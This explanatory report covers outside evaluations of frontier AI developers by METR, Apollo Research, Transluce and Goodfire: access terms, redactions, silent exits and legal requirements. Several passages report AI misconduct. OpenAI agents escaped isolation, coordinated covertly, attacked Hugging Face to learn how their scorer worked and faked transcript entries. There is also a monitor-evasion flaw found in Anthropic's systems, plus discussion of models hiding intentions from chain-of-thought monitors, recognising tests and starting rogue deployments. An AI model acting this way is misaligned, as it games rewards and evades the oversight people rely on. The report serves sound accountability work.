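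METR also holds confidential information from several competing companies at once. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, the model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its answers. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations. They learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because an outsider could ask about one model after another and work out by elimination which ones METR can access.

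METR's staff are not allowed to use non-public information when commenting on a developer, except in official publications. This protects the companies but also leaves the public almost entirely dependent on the published reviews to learn what the staff saw.

METR (2026) reports two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of the system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

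### The first review of a sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its Claude models would take harmful actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. On 20 August it gave METR a draft that showed which passages it planned to remove, and asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions.

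METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how METR tested the argument. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, similar to one it had used with OpenAI. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew about every tool and setting needed to get the model's best performance. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched.

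The checklist exposed a mistake in one of Anthropic's answers. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first said its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

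METR still had three significant criticisms and nine minor ones. The significant ones were:

- Anthropic expected a model with bad motives to reveal them in its reasoning. METR thought the model might act on simple motives without writing anything about them.
- METR thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not behaved better in tests because it recognised them.
- Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models. If the company took no precautions, even a fairly limited model might manage it.

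METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. It also disclosed that an earlier version of its review had listed six significant criticisms and 17 minor ones. Some of the criticisms in the final version were new, so readers can't work out exactly how many of the earlier ones Anthropic dealt with, but they can see that the review led to changes.

The redactions were fairly small. Anthropic removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how those models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. It said publishing these details could reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse AI. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the removed passages and judged the redactions justified on balance.

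Only two of the redacted items mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, adjusted for better algorithms, and the other was the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report said that METR had received this information. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Without this check, a company could secretly delete an awkward passage.

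The public still had to take much on trust. METR published its checklist questions but not the answers. It could not directly verify the computing estimates, and it had managed to interview only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew of an error, METR would have had a 10% chance of finding it with one interview and about a 65% chance with ten (1 − 0.9^10).

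A non-disclosure agreement also required METR to get Anthropic's approval before publishing the review. METR understood that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. But that understanding was informal, so METR would have had little to rely on if Anthropic had disliked the conclusion.

### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again worried that the model might have recognised the tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a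 major incident.

METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic had also assessed the risk that AI would automate research and development, including the development of better AI. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its entry-level researchers, so the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. The model scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

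METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who all thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

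Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no evidence that the company had pressured anyone to change their mind. But if some employees misread the question and answered too high while others answered too low, checking only the high answers corrects only the errors that make the model look more dangerous. Anthropic also counted one of the five as believing the model fell short of the threshold, although that person never answered the question directly.

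METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers altogether. For example, it could run and analyse all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without METR's review, the public would have seen a reassuring conclusion and had little idea how weak the survey behind it was. Evidence from public use isn't available for a model that a company has not yet released.

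METR published two versions of this review. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the updated version accounts for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. The update drops the criticism about the missing answer, which Anthropic was going to disclose, and the criticism that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. The verdict stayed the same, and METR (2026) recommends reading the original. Publishing both versions lets a company correct its mistakes while keeping them on record.

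Anthropic could have vetoed this review, a right METR wants to remove from future agreements. But METR could announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. The lack of redactions is only limited evidence of openness, because Anthropic had already left much of its internal evidence out of the risk report, and METR did not examine whether that was appropriate.

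### Four companies and a silent exit

Anthropic wrote the reports that METR reviewed in these cases, so it chose the arguments. METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) itself and chose the question. It asked whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

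Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR also drew on an earlier exercise in which it had tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

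METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, so the companies could probably have shut them down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. These conclusions depend on unreleased models and the companies' internal safeguards, so outsiders could not have reached them by testing public products.

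Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR also disclosed several other terms that favoured the companies.

Any company could withdraw from METR's review without public disclosure until it approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company started and then withdrew.

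Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and half of those 20 leave when they realise what the inspector will write, while every other company stays. Then 10 of the remaining 90 have a serious problem, and a reader who didn't know about the exits would put the rate at 11% instead of 20%.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR opened its report with a redaction statement, saying that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. This lets METR warn readers when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence without revealing anything confidential. The Huawei board did something similar when it said that its reports had no confidential annex.

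But a redaction statement relies on the inspector's judgement of what is important. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not consider the details important enough to mention individually.

METR also disclosed that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Omitting such claims is normal editing, but METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions, for example by making it fairly reluctant to challenge redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes it harder for a customer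 or regulator to tell which one has the weakest safeguards.

METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer rules on disclosure in future assessments. Few inspectors describe their own compromises this openly. Readers can tell from the disclosures which way the report is likely to be biased, but not by how much.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

In August 2026 METR staff began an embedded assessment of Anthropic, meaning that they worked inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied office space and company equipment, and compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

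The first result was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR assessed whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it also studied results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

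METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, such as those a computer can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

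acceleration = recent rate of improvement / earlier rate of improvement

The table gives METR's estimates and converts each into months of progress at the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Earlier progress now made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
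| With other developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |

The last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier rate looks lower than it really was. Suppose the score has recently risen by 21 points a year and seems to have risen by 11 before that, so the acceleration, the ratio of the two rates, is 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 15 points a year, the acceleration is only 1.4. METR's other explanation was that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

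METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

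The public had previously relied mainly on the companies for this kind of information. It now had an outside estimate, with a wide range and several reasons why it might be wrong. Still, Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the figure is only modest evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

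### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report. METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR stated that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's access had grown since 2025, but much of what it gained stayed secret.

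| Review | What METR saw | What companies could do before publication | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one interview | Review the text for confidential information | Changed nothing |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement, written answers | Redact or veto | Neither |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and unpublished information from four companies | Redact their own information or leave silently | Removed some supporting details |
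| Acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data, about 15 interviews, private risk report | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic said that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because if the evidence reveals which research methods work best, publishing it could speed up the whole industry and add to the risks of rapid progress that the report covers. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much safety motivated them.

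METR partly made up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the hidden items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can use the table to judge Anthropic's reason for the redactions. A competitor could learn what to work on next from a detailed account of a bottleneck. A single figure for the overall improvement in algorithms would seem to reveal less, so the case for hiding it is weaker.

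Seeing the hidden evidence would not necessarily settle the question, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence, and that the doubling was the view of most of the staff involved. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. That is a lot of trust to place in one small team, especially as people are already acting on its findings. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote four days later, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

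METR disclosed two other problems, according to Bot Mutiny. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. As the KPMG case showed, inspectors often have the skills that the companies they inspect want. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

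The other problem was that Anthropic cancelled part of the assessment before METR had reached any conclusion on it. That part was meant to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Under the auditing rule that Brundage and colleagues want to borrow, a refusal without a good reason should count against the company. But the cancellation was disclosed, so readers know that nobody has verified the split.

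Under the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, it can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in categories of sensitive information defined in advance, EconoTimes reports. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. Huawei could also argue commercial secrecy to the board that oversaw its inspectors, but the British government had the final say.

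### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access was most useful where it could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up its research, and gave METR a private version.

According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's early measures of progress pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

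The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure reliably, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when its AI is improving, or is about to improve, at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the change. Readers of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was still below the threshold, when the private version showed that the company was not sure.

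METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani report.

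Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its central estimate was below two, but the wording left out the uncertainty, which was the most important part. In the same week as METR's review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

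Outsiders had only the public version, so they could not have found the discrepancy. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's account of the private version, but it let METR publish enough to show that the public report had been misleading.

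## Outside assessors inside OpenAI, and the terms proposed for such work

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI. The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and ongoing access. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

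The promises came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested AI models shortly before release, usually over the kind of internet connection customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

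Some weaknesses are also hard to find from outside. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents. Changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the traffic could escape monitoring. METR thought this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote testers need passwords or keys, which someone could steal, whereas visitors can use the company's own devices in a secure room. But visitors may overhear conversations or see things unrelated to their assessment, and a company can't control this as easily as access to a folder of documents.

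### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this over the summer. It invited in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July some agents found that they could leave messages in a system they all used to install software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

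Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, and METR found small fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Inspectors of AI systems may therefore have to consider whether the model has tampered with the evidence, even if the company has been honest.

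The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. It restricted them to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all of their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI covered the wider story in its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

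Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that the investigators also could not question the main model involved. This was a serious limit because they couldn't test what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far too many for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". This used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. According to the forum comments, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no evidence that this was deliberate,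 but an inspector who needs the company's model to read the evidence could be misled if that model were hiding other agents' misconduct.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to 30. METR admitted it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this concern had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

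OpenAI allowed METR to publish embarrassing findings about the company in detail, so one forum reader's argument that nobody could call such a report independent seems too harsh. But OpenAI chose the questions, and the public had to rely on the company's own account of how it had responded and what it would fix.

### Four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first three already evaluated AI models. Goodfire is an interpretability company, which means it studies what happens inside models as they work.

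| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; monitoring records; some researchers | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Continuing work, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
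| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; safety documents | Six weeks from early December |

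(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)

Apollo's assessment is the most systematic. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's attempts to align or control it.
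2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. No model has attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect a model's reasoning about it.

These claims are specific enough to check. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third, for instance.

The third claim is worth little without the fourth. Suppose a model has tried to disable its monitoring three times, and OpenAI had a 50% chance of noticing each attempt. If the detections are independent, there is a 12.5% chance (0.5³) that OpenAI's records show none of the attempts. With a 90% chance of noticing each one, the figure falls to 0.1%. Apollo therefore has to find out how good the monitors are before it can rely much on a clean record.

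To check the first claim, Apollo needs to look at training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model showing that the rate at which references to possible evaluation appeared in its reasoning rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. They also warn that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from the model's reasoning, so someone who tested only the finished model would miss them.

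Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than repeat them. A recent example from Anthropic shows why this could be useful. Its model "Hacker-Opus" was strongly inclined to seek rewards by cheating and very willing to take part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it.

METR has more freedom to look for surprises. OpenAI chose the training run and agreed to the access, but within those limits METR decides what to look for and which experiments to run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

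Goodfire's role is less like an inspector's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to believe they are safe than an inspector's work would.

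### Control over publication

A year earlier, OpenAI's standard terms were much stricter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers, which required them to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms themselves as confidential, so a tester who explained why a report lacked detail could have breached the agreement.

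Apollo and Transluce have both announced what they can publish under the new agreements.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can't publish | Information from conversations with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
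| What the assessor can say about limits | The conditions of its work, any refusal by OpenAI to confirm information, and the effect of redactions | What access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and the effect on its conclusions |
| Reports | Two public reports | One public report, and an unredacted version for a board committee |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also covers money, staff and disputes. Like METR, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact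 at OpenAI, and can then take the dispute to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly.

Apollo's terms introduce company attestation, a formal statement by the company confirming something an assessor learned informally. There is a decent case for requiring one, since an employee who says over lunch that a monitor has been broken for weeks might be mistaken or mean a different monitor. If OpenAI confirms the claim, it takes responsibility for the claim's accuracy.

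But OpenAI also gets to choose which stories to confirm. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten things that bear on safety, six reassuring and four worrying. OpenAI confirms all the reassuring ones and two of the worrying ones, and Apollo can't establish the other two for itself. The report would then contain eight items, of which 25% are worrying instead of 40%. Apollo's right to disclose refusals helps a lot, because readers would know that OpenAI had declined to confirm two things and could be suspicious, even without knowing what they were.

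The ban on publishing results about internal models is a bigger problem. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found something alarming about such a model, it could tell the board committee but not the public. The restriction protects OpenAI's unreleased work from competitors, but it applies to the models that outsiders have no other way to test. In its report on the attack, METR was at least able to describe what the internal model's agents did.

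OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to the principles for outside assessors it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). American audit firms get 12 months to fix some problems before their inspectors publish them. A delay makes sense if publishing a flaw would help someone exploit it, but it should have a deadline so that a slow repair can't keep the finding secret indefinitely.

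OpenAI and its assessors did at least announce most of this work before it began, which makes a silent exit much harder.

### How "employee-like" is the access?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to that. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to people on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with anyone else who approaches them. None of the assessors can read the messages that OpenAI's employees send each other on Slack.

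OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

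The approved list is hard to defend. Suppose 100 employees work on the systems under review and five of them know of a serious problem. If the assessors could choose 20 people at random, they would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. If OpenAI chooses the 20, it could leave out all five, perhaps unintentionally, by picking its most experienced spokespeople. An employee who is worried about the company may also be reluctant to approach an assessor if the assessor has to tell the company about the contact.

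OpenAI has better reasons to withhold Slack messages. Charnock and colleagues note that internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and business plans, and that employees who know outsiders are reading may censor themselves or move their conversations elsewhere. Material a company shares can also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Even so, OpenAI could let assessors search particular channels or request messages about a particular incident.

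Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a separate set of promises, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz fears that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge but hopes the pilots will lead to something closer to it. Transluce's case offers some reason for hope, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

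### Measured against the proposed standards

OpenAI was right that nobody had an agreed standard, but it had several proposals to draw on. Two months before the pilots, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
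2. The company brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and the process has a time limit.
4. The company can't retaliate for unflattering findings, for example with a lawsuit, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
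5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI does well on the second condition because its four assessors have different skills and examine different parts of the problem. Transluce largely meets the first condition. It takes no money from OpenAI and controls its own report, except for the redactions and the ban on results about internal models. It is less clear that Goodfire meets the first condition, because the letter rules out other significant commercial business between evaluator and company.

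The third condition is partly met. Transluce and Apollo can describe their terms, and the board committee will see Transluce's full findings. But Transluce has to go through OpenAI's staff before taking a dispute to the committee, and OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than the letter's list of critical interests.

On the fourth condition, Transluce's announcement mentions no protection against lawsuits, and OpenAI could respond to unwelcome findings by declining to go ahead with the fuller assessment in 2027. The pilots clearly fail the fifth.

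Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity. They later accepted less access than they had demanded in it. This was probably sensible, since they might otherwise have had none, and Transluce has been open about the shortfall. But it also shows how weak an evaluator's position is when a company can refuse access.

Charnock and colleagues go into more detail about what assessors should examine. They want assessments to cover at least three areas:

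- how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally
- what restricts those agents, such as isolation from the internet and limits on what they can open or change
- whether the models are aligned, both during training and afterwards

The pilots focus on the third area, and METR's planned work on monitors would add to the first. None of the four assessors has announced a focus on the second, even though the July attack started with agents that escaped their isolation. Charnock and colleagues had not heard of anyone trying an embedded assessment of those restrictions. They acknowledge that companies may be reluctant to allow one because the details would help an attacker.

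Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessments, because a company may change its models, monitors and permissions soon after an inspector leaves. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents. One-off reviews are also weaker because a company may agree to them mainly when it expects a good result. Resident bank examiners already assess banks continuously. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present.

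By this measure, six weeks and four months are short. Transluce's pilot will probably end by mid-January, and OpenAI could introduce a new model the week after. Anthropic has gone further by promising its evaluators ongoing access, although it redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every three months, and companies should state publicly which recommendations they will follow, when, and why they reject the others. They also want companies to grant requests for relevant information by default and to give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. Transluce can tell the public that OpenAI refused a request, but nothing in Transluce's announcement requires OpenAI to explain the refusal or act on Transluce's findings.

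Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's own pilot follows this design closely. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. For example, a developer could publish a report that disproves one of the four claims and still continue training the model.

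Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, the highest of which requires continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. The pilots are probably near the bottom because they are short, OpenAI controls the access, and the assessors can't rule out that it has withheld something. METR's and Apollo's direct work with versions of models saved during training provides better evidence than a company's written answers, but OpenAI still selects the material.

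OpenAI's assessors also lack the kind of overseer that Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors. If an assessor did poor work, the public would have to rely on rival evaluators, forum readers or a later incident to expose it.

### What the law requires

The pilots are voluntary, so OpenAI could decide not to repeat them. Charnock and colleagues name two sets of rules, one in Illinois and one in the European Union, that require some outside scrutiny.

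Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party each year for an independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that makes it publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards against them. The audit is closer to checking a company's procedures than to testing its models. Because the developer hires the auditor itself, it may be able to pick a lenient one.

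Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" take part in testing their models. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of these models since August 2026. The code doesn't require evaluators to work inside the company, and an evaluator who tests a nearly finished model over the internet would miss much of what happens in training.

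California's SB 53 requires the developer to send the state regular summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI, by default every three months. Officials can see what the company believes, but this requirement doesn't include a check by an outsider.

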